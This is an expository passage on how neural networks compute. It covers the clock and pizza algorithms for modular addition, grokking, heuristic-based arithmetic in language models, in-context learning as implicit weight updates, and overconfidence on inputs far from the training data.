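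With a larger *p*, a single frequency leaves very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. If the network used only *k* = 14 with *p* = 113, the right answer would score 1 and a candidate eight away would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the candidate eight away scores only about 1.4, because two of its other cosines are negative.

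The evidence for this reading is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every other frequency from the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies were slightly harmful. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. But this account failed Palumbo and colleagues' stricter comparison of intermediate values, which suggests that the network's arithmetic is messier than the formulas.

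### From memorising to a rule

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 sweeps through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss on training pairs with the five frequencies removed and on all pairs with only those frequencies kept.

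- For the first 1,400 sweeps, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400 sweeps, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was building the clock algorithm alongside its memorised answers.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 sweeps, the memorised solution faded and the test loss suddenly fell.

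So the algorithm formed gradually, and most of it was in place before test results improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies a wider family of mathematical operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution interfering with the general one.

The shift depends on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each update. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the clock algorithm does, so switching to the algorithm lets a network reduce its weights and still get its training answers right. The networks did not grok when Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay without replacing it with something similar.

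This qualifies the contrast with Karmiloff-Smith's children, because weight decay keeps changing a network after it has learned to answer the training examples correctly. The result resembles redescription in that a compact rule replaces a set of memorised cases, but the network can still use the rule only for addition.

### The pizza algorithm

A network can also learn modular addition by a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with *p* = 59. In one transformer, they fixed the attention heads to give every token the same weight, which removed the network's easiest way to multiply. This network still placed numbers on circles and got every answer right, but it averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

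On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, directly across the centre. All pairs that sum to 1 have midpoints on this one line. Each of the other answers has its own line, and the area nearest to each line forms two opposite slices of a pizza.

To find the right slice, the network needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute easily. It uses the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*, which in effect doubles the angle. Both 15° and 195° become 30°, the position of 1. The score for each frequency is then approximately

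|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. For 9 + 3 on the clock face, it is zero because the midpoint is the centre. The midpoint for 8 + 2 is also the centre, but 8 + 2 gives 10 and 9 + 3 gives 0, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish the two sums.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that in this network, unlike an ordinary one, the scores for correct answers depended on the difference between the inputs. When they reduced the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at some differences. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle covers input pairs that another handles badly. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

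Both full networks answered perfectly, but many other networks that answered perfectly used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6–12% for networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is a way to identify a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Whether the two networks follow the same rule therefore depends partly on how much detail the rule includes.

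### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models that learn arithmetic from examples in their training text also learn an algorithm for it. They studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) using bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and every answer was a single token. Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right.

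Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later feed-forward blocks, about 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, performed most of the computation.

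Many of these units respond to a recognisable numerical pattern:

- Range: one unit is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.
- Remainder: another is active when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5.
- Digits: a third is active when the answer has a 6 in the tens place.
- Equal numbers: some units are active when the two numbers are the same, and in subtraction they raise the score of 0.

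The answer to 226 − 68 is 158, so the 150–180 unit raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other units raise the scores of other overlapping sets of numbers. No unit singles out 158, but their contributions add up to make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of pattern. The standard was fairly loose, because a unit passed if 60% of the sums that activated it most strongly fitted the pattern. Two ablation experiments, in which the researchers disabled units, provide better evidence. In the first, disabling all units of one type reduced accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In the second, the researchers chose individual sums and disabled units whose patterns each sum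 fitted. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of units with unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Pythia's developers published versions of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm. They found no sign of one. In the earliest version that was reasonably good at arithmetic, the same kind of knockout already severely impaired its arithmetic, and the number of heuristic units grew gradually as training continued.

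The heuristics explain how Llama3-8B builds an answer much better than they explain why it gets a particular sum wrong. On average, more units matched the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right, so a shortage of matching units doesn't seem to explain the errors. The units' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly lower for the wrong sums.

### A clock inside the heuristics?

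In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. All three models represented each number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

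Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this shape by patching in a fitted helix instead of the real activation for one of the numbers. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The helix for *a* + *b* also appeared at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They concluded that the models add by a form of the clock algorithm.

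The two accounts may be partly compatible. A unit that is active when an answer leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 could be responding to the circle that repeats every 5. A unit that is active for a range of answers could be responding to the line or the largest circle. In support of this, Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model individual hidden units in GPT-J with helices. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features play a part but think other features are involved too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, also splits addition between a path for the answer's rough size and a path for its finer details.

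Even if these models use a clock, it isn't a general rule for addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, where both numbers were below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, where numbers went up to 300. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose their prompts separately, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, the helix captured less of what the model used than a standard statistical summary of the activations did.

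### Symbols, words and code

A language model's accuracy at arithmetic can depend on how the problem is written. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplications written as Python code, 75.4% of those written in symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the model uses different hidden units for each format or the same units with varying success.

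In Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, the most important units for arithmetic in each format overlapped most among the top 50–100 per layer, so the formats share a core of units. Disabling the shared units badly damaged arithmetic in every format, whereas disabling the same number of random units had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100–500 shared units per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance. The earlier layers and the attention heads stayed intact, so this shows only that the later feed-forward stage is shared.

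When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they also tried to repair the failure by copying the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random units' activations corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues infer that most of these failures come from the wrong activations in a circuit shared across formats, not from a separate circuit for each format. However, the successful run had already solved the same problem, and these units help produce the answer, so the transfer may have supplied the answer itself without repairing the calculation. The transfer does show that later parts of the model can use the activations regardless of the format they came from.

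The units also don't respond to the same patterns in every format. On average, only 30.6% had identical sets of labels in all three formats, and addition had the highest share at 53.9%. Many of the others had partly overlapping labels. Still, the model seems to reuse its knowledge of arithmetic across formats, which Hinton's network could not do with nationality.

### Are networks only collections of heuristics?

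*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that combinations of heuristics are a useful model of everything neural networks compute. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a person can understand, such as "if the input mentions Michael Jordan, add 'basketball player'". Under this hypothesis, networks might still search or plan, but they would do so by combining heuristics.

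The author concedes that some versions of this idea are impossible to refute. If the bag can hold any number of heuristics, any computation can be broken down into simple pieces. One could list the hidden units in Nanda and colleagues' network, note which sums activate each one, and call the list a bag of heuristics. The hypothesis would then fit any network, whether or not it followed a rule, and so would predict nothing.

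The claim that a trained network uses many heuristics becomes testable if a heuristic is defined as a partial rule, one that can't solve the whole task by itself. The clock network is then evidence against the claim. Because its modulus, 113, is prime, a single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score for every pair of inputs, and the other frequencies only widen the margin. A unit that favours answers between 150 and 180 does fit the definition, since it can't single out 158 by itself. The pizza network is an intermediate case because each circle fails on certain pairs and other circles compensate.

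The networks also differ in how much a short description can predict. Five frequencies and one formula predict nearly all the scores in the clock network. The pizza formula also predicts which sums will fail when only one circle remains. For Llama3-8B, the description is a list of about 3,200 units for each operator, and it has not predicted which sums the model will get wrong. A shorter description may exist, and the helix could be part of it.

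The author answers the charge that the hypothesis is empty by saying it claims that people will be able to understand the pieces. This could turn out to be false. So far, 9% of the important units in Llama3-8B match none of the known patterns. The author also points out that the evidence is biased towards heuristics, because simple pieces are easier to find than complex structures. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since they defined their types by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

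Another part of the hypothesis is that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Tests of compositional generalisation can check this. For now, the hypothesis describes arithmetic in language models fairly well, but it does not hold for all networks unless "heuristic" is defined to include almost anything.

### What favours a compact rule

A network is more likely to learn a compact rule if the task has one. The past tense has a regular pattern, but a network that learned only that pattern would get the exceptions wrong. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even within modular arithmetic, some operations have no known algorithm as clean as the one for addition.

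Training must also penalise memorising. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weaker weight decay considerably delayed the shift to the clock algorithm. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and performance on training and test pairs improved together. With 30% of the pairs, the network needed thousands more sweeps to learn the test pairs after its training answers were perfect. Someone who had stopped training then would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

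The network's design influences which rule it learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how far the attention heads could depart from giving every token equal weight. Networks with more freedom tended to learn the clock, while those with less tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks needed more freedom before they tended to learn the clock, probably because extra width helps the other layers more than attention. Design also affects how many frequencies a network uses. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

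Researchers established these conditions in small networks that only did one kind of sum. A language model has to predict many kinds of text, and a rule for addition improves its predictions for only a small part of that text. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that models settle on simple heuristics early and then keep reinforcing them, but they leave open whether stronger regularization of the weights would help. The form of the input may also matter. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, so it can't directly line up the digits and carry. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

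## How can behaviour change when the weights do not?

A language model can adapt to examples or instructions in its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model can sort the people in Hinton's family trees by nationality without further training. Given the prompt "Victoria: English. Marco: Italian. James:", it will probably continue with "English". If the prompt instead labelled Victoria "female" and Marco "male", the model would probably continue with "male", using the same weights.

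The learned mapping is the same for both prompts, and only the input differs. The puzzle is how a fixed calculation can use part of its input to determine how to process the rest.

### How attention uses the examples

An ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. An attention head also multiplies activations by each other. At each token, it uses fixed weights to compute three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the current token's query with every earlier token's key, and the result determines how much of that token's value to add. In the simplest version, linear attention, the output for a current token *x* that follows a context *C* is

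*A*(*C*, *x*) = *vₓ* + Σᵢ (*qₓ* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

where *i* runs over the tokens of the context. The product *qₓ* · *kᵢ* does the job that a weight does in an ordinary layer, but the prompt sets it afresh each time. Most language models also rescale these products so that they are positive and add up to 1.

### One step of gradient descent in a forward pass

Suppose each example is a pair (*x*, *y*) from a straight line *y* = *wx*, and the network must predict *y* for a new *x*. An ordinary training program could find the slope *w* by gradient descent, the same procedure that trained the toy network at the start. With the loss ½ Σ(*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² and a step size η, one step changes *w* to

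*w′* = *w* − η Σ(*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*

Linear attention can make the same prediction in a single forward pass. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a set of weights that does this, adapting a 2023 result by von Oswald and colleagues. Each example enters as a token (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), and the question enters as (*x*, 0). The weights make each example's key −η*xᵢ*, the question's query *x*, and every value a copy of its token. A final layer multiplies the first number of the attention output by the starting slope *w* and the second by −1, then adds them. The result is

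*w*(*x* − η Σ*xᵢ*²*x*) + η Σ*xᵢyᵢx* = *w′x*

With *w* = 0, η = 0.2, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question *x* = 3, the products of query and key are −0.2 × 1 × 3 = −0.6 and −0.2 × 2 × 3 = −1.2. They scale the two *y* values to −1.2 and −4.8, which add up to −6, and the final layer turns this into 6. One step of gradient descent gives the same answer, because *w′* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and 2 × 3 = 6. The answer is exact because the line's true slope is 2.

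Given (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same weights produce a slope of 3, so the earlier slope of 2 was not stored in them. One step from zero gives the true slope multiplied by η Σ*xᵢ*². For inputs of 1 and 2, this factor is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the network gets every slope right.

If the prompt instead contains (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also lie on the line with slope 2, the factor becomes 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the network computes a slope of 8 and answers 24 instead of 6. A step size of 0.05 would have worked, but the step size is built into the weights and the network cannot adjust it. The prompt changes what the network learns but not the learning procedure, which can fail outside the range it was trained for.

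This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that transformers with linear attention learned updates resembling gradient descent when trained on such tasks. It is less clear what ordinary transformers do. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that some researchers have argued for second-order methods, which also account for how the slope of the loss changes. Such a method could adjust its step to the size of the inputs and would avoid the error above.

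### The context as a change of weights

The main result of Dherin and colleagues applies to any kind of attention. Consider a block in which attention feeds into a feed-forward block whose first layer has the weight matrix *W*. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output for the question alone and *A*(*C*, *x*) the output for the same question with the context. To remove the context without affecting the block's output, it is enough to find a change Δ*W* for which

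(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

Let δ = *A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*), the difference that the context makes to the attention output. Subtracting *W* *A*(*x*) from both sides leaves Δ*W* *A*(*x*) = *W*δ. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ*W* = (*W*δ) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

The column *W*δ is the amount by which the context shifts each hidden unit's total. The row *A*(*x*)ᵀ makes the change depend on the question's activations. When the change is multiplied by *A*(*x*), the product *A*(*x*)ᵀ*A*(*x*) equals ‖*A*(*x*)‖², the squared length of the activations, so dividing by ‖*A*(*x*)‖² leaves exactly *W*δ. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The formula works whenever *A*(*x*) is not zero.

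For example, suppose a hidden unit has weights (3, 1). The question alone gives the activations (1, 0), so the unit's total is 3. With the context, the activations are (1, 2) and the total is 5. Then δ is (0, 2), *W*δ is 2, and Δ*W* is (2, 0). The new weights (5, 1) give a total of 5 from the question alone.

In this example, the context raised the second activation, but the formula changed the first weight. It had to change that weight because the question alone leaves the second activation at zero. So the formula gives weights that produce the same result but does not describe how the network produced it. Dherin and colleagues likewise say that the hardware never carries out this weight change.

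Real blocks also add their input to their output, so a second change is needed, to the block's constant terms. Dherin and colleagues made both changes in every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship), and the outputs of the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position and to the form of normalisation that transformers use in practice, and confirmed it in a five-layer transformer.

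The theorem does not by itself show that a language model learns as it reads, because the equivalence holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Nothing in the example made 5 a better total than 3, and a network that gave worse answers after reading the examples would also have a Δ*W*. Dherin and colleagues also show that the successive changes, as each token arrives, can be written as gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions can be written that way. The change also differs for each question, whereas an actual weight update would carry over from one question to the next.

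Stronger evidence comes from comparing the implied weight changes with real training. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer already trained on linear regression and showed it examples in its context. They also trained its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The two methods reduced the error at similar rates, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer transformer, they also fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 questions about the same context. This change nearly reproduced the context's effect on 100 new questions, so here the context acted much like one weight change applied to every question. Both experiments used linear regression, and Innocenti and Achour left tests on language models to future work.

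### Retrieving a task or inferring one

Examples in a prompt can help a model recognise a task it learned in training, or they can let it learn a new one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls the first retrieval-based in-context learning and the second true in-context learning. Retrieval would be enough for the prompt about Victoria and Marco, since training text often mentions people's nationalities.

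Some early evidence suggested that models use the examples in a prompt to retrieve a task they already know. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving models examples with random labels did not greatly reduce their accuracy, so the models could not have been relying on the labels to learn the task. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models did begin to learn from switched labels.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains to distinguish two ways a transformer can predict a sequence. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities described it completely. They drew *K* tables at random and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those *K* chains. A network could succeed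 by identifying the chain and using a stored table, or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself, but only the second method works on a new chain.

The networks developed a different circuit for each method. In the retrieval circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and attention in the second layer averages these codes over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain. The last feed-forward block combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted according to chain B's table.

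The inference circuit is an induction head. Its first attention layer copies each state to the position after it. The second layer attends to positions where this copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is 4, the circuit averages the states that followed 4 earlier in the sequence.

Which circuit a network used depended on the number of training chains and on how long it trained:

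- With fewer than about 94 chains, it learned retrieval and failed on new chains.
- With between 94 and about 7,000, it learned the induction head first and could handle new chains. With enough further training, it switched to retrieval and lost this ability.
- With more than about 7,000, it should keep the induction head indefinitely. This limit is an extrapolation from how long the switch took at smaller values of *K*, and a second method put it nearer 5,000.

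The middle range is the reverse of the grokking in Nanda and colleagues' addition networks. In those networks, the memorised and general solutions both fitted the training data, and weight decay favoured the general one. In the middle range, a stored table predicts better than an estimate from a short sequence, so memorising lowers the training loss.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to the memorisation circuit. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by adding the chain's identity to the network's input, the threshold rose tenfold. Chance also plays a part, because with 94 chains some random starts produced an induction head and others never did. The upper limit seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version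 of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector cut the limit by a factor of ten.

Task vectors also occur in language models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes extracting them from the activations at the last token of a prompt, and conjectures that each is a weighted sum of the examples. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), transferring such a representation into a prompt without examples restores the model's accuracy on the task, though more complicated tasks, such as those with several subtasks, rely on more spread-out information. Finding a task vector does not prove that a model retrieved the task, because Gibson and colleagues found that their simplified retrieval circuit could also handle new chains if the vector was large enough to hold a whole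 table and the training chains were diverse enough.

### Learning a cipher from the prompt

Retrieval is harder to separate from inference in a language model, because no one can list every task in its training text. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, disguised familiar tasks to address this. In one task, the prompt contained product reviews labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. They replaced part of the model's vocabulary with unrelated words of similar frequency. In the consistent version, every "love" might become "today", while in the inconsistent version each "love" became a different random word. Both versions disguised the same words, but only the consistent one used a fixed substitution that the model could learn.

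With 20 examples and 60% of the vocabulary disguised, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly in the consistent version and 64.7% in the inconsistent one. With 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four datasets, accuracy with 20 examples was higher in the consistent version in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate overall, but the gap between the two versions was no wider than in the 8B model.

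The models therefore inferred something from the prompt, though not necessarily the cipher. A model could associate "today" with positive reviews without decoding it as "love". When Fang and colleagues examined the activations, they found only weak signs that the models were decoding the words. Even the simpler association would count as inference, since "today" does not signal praise in ordinary text. But the gain is small compared with what the models achieved using the undisguised words and what they had already learned about the task.

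### How training tasks shape what a model can infer

Gibson and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, but a model trained on many similar tasks may still be unprepared for a different one. Goddard and colleagues studied this with linear regression. Each task was a vector *w* of ten numbers, and the network had to learn from examples how to calculate *y* = *w* · *x*. Every *w* had length 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space.

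They trained 12 transformers on tasks from caps of different sizes, all centred on the same point of the sphere. The half-angle, the distance from the centre of the cap to its edge, ranged from 15° to 180°, which is the whole sphere. Each prompt gave 50 examples. Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse on tasks outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the centre. With random noise in the answers, the transition moved to about 135°.

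This transition is striking, but a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of that surface lies near the equator. These networks therefore had only a small region left to extrapolate to, although it contained the tasks least like those at the centre of the cap.

Goddard and colleagues trained a further 480 models, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the size of the cap. Models trained on too few tasks handled only those tasks. Models trained on many similar tasks could learn new ones from the same cap, while those trained on many varied tasks could learn new ones from anywhere on the sphere. However, when the prompt contained few examples, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate on their own kind of task than least squares, the standard method for fitting a line.

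The general models succeeded because they were not ideal predictors for their training tasks. An ideal predictor for a given cap would infer only tasks inside it, since every training task lies there. The trained networks had learned the cap's limits imperfectly, so they did better than this predictor on tasks outside it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a different family of tasks, that diverse training can let a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training, and reports the same effect in transformers such as GPT-2.

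Adding training tasks doesn't always help, though. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simple linear-attention model. The error depends on alignment, roughly whether the test tasks vary most in the same directions as the training tasks. When alignment was poor, more training tasks could increase the error. They also ranked different test tasks by alignment and by the error of an ordinary two-layer transformer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.39 when the tasks were ranked by a standard similarity measure instead of alignment.

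When training tasks were scarce, Letey and colleagues' formula gave a lower error if the training mix concentrated on fewer directions than if it matched the test mix exactly, because the model learned a few directions well instead of many poorly. Concentrating too much raised the error again.

Rare tasks pose a similar trade-off. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved an upper limit on the error of a perfectly trained predictor. The part that depends on the training distribution is proportional to

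log(1/π(θ)) / *T*

where *T* is the number of observations in the prompt and π(θ) is the density that the training distribution gives to the task θ. A task with a density of 0.0001 has a limit twice as high as one with a density of 0.01, so it needs about twice as many observations to bring this part down to the same level. If the density is zero, the error need not vanish however long the prompt is. Goddard and colleagues' networks could escape this problem because they were not perfect predictors in this sense.

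A distribution with heavy tails, which includes more extreme tasks, should therefore prepare a model better for unusual ones. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression, using task distributions with the same variance but different tails. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails worked best for tests close to the training distribution and heavier tails for tests far from it. With few training tasks, the heavier tails lost their advantage. In another experiment, the networks predicted random processes in which earlier values influenced later ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this influence was strong, but hardly changed it when the influence was weak.

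### Learning new rules from a document

Real-world tasks often come with a document to learn from instead of a list of examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading language models on 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents written or adapted by experts. For example, a model had to decide court cases under the laws of a fictional country. Other documents changed real facts or definitions, so a model had to follow the document even where it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The prompts averaged 10,400 tokens.

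Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the knowledge already in its weights was almost never enough. With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on the hardest type of task, which required models to discover laws in data or reason about simulated environments. Dou and colleagues traced many of the failures to models ignoring information in the documents.

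In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues reported in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that frontier models still solved fewer than 24% of such tasks. They tried twelve methods of finding relevant passages, reflecting on answers and checking them, but gained little over supplying the full document. The models also had to work out what a good answer required, such as a particular format or a rule specific to the document. The users' requests left out 76.7% of these requirements, but 95.5% could be traced to the documents, so the models usually had the instructions they needed but often failed to apply them.

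## What does a fixed mapping do with inputs unlike its training data?

A trained network produces an output for any input of the right form, even one unlike anything in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those it was trained on. In covariate shift, a widely studied kind, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of animals may have to classify pencil sketches, where the correct label for a dog is still "dog".

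### Why the training data leave the answer open

Suppose a network's training examples map 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The function *y* = *x* fits them perfectly, but so does *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three inputs. For an input of 3, the two functions give 3 and 9. Both have zero training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. More examples would rule out the second function, but one could always construct another that fits them all.

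*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) relates this problem to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if any function could have produced the training data, no learning method beats any other on average at inputs outside those data. In practice some functions are far more plausible than others, and a method does well if it tends to learn the plausible ones. Researchers call this tendency the method's inductive bias. Low training error doesn't reveal this bias, so researchers have to test networks on unfamiliar inputs.

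### Growing confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is

exp(*f₁*) / (exp(*f₁*) + exp(*f₂*))

where *f₁* and *f₂* are the scores. People often treat the highest probability as the network's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this confidence can approach 100% on inputs that have nothing to do with any class.

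Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The possible inputs to such a network fall into a finite number of regions within which no unit switches on or off. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Now take an input *x* and multiply it by an ever larger number α. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. The scaled input moves along a straight line, so it can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of class *k* is

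*f_k*(α*x*) = α(*v_k* · *x*) + *a_k*

where *v_k* and *a_k* are the weights and the constant for that class in that region. Unless two classes tie exactly, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α.

For example, suppose the two scores are 2*s* and *s*, where *s* grows as the input moves away from the training data. The confidence in the first class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), which is 73% at *s* = 1 and over 99% at *s* = 5. Confidence rises because it depends on the difference between the scores, which grows from 1 to 5. The input at *s* = 5 contains no better evidence for the class than the input at *s* = 1. Dividing every score by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it.

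Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. A network trained on handwritten digits typically needed a factor of only 1.5, and one trained on small photographs needed 8.1. Scaling pushes many pixels past their maximum brightness, so the scaled images were no longer valid, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to valid images. But when they clipped the pixels to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

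Without this scaling, noise had a weaker effect. The digit network's average confidence was 46% on noise and 99% on real digits. But 46% is still too high, since guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

Training the digit network to give low-confidence predictions on noise raised the typical factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but it could not remove the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network that dominates the others far from the data. It proves that this keeps confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high.

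### Drifting towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that many networks' outputs moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each.

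They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as photographs to sketches and product pictures to clip art. To measure each shift, they trained a separate small classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones. The more easily this classifier told the two apart, the closer the original network's outputs tended to be to the constant.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights respond strongly to patterns common in training and weakly to others. Suppose a unit has weights (1, 0) and a constant of 0.5. Familiar activations of (3, 0) give a total of 3.5. Unfamiliar activations of (0, 3) are just as large but give only 0.5, the constant. Over many layers the input has less and less influence, and the constants largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone produced an output close to the best guess possible without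 seeing the input.

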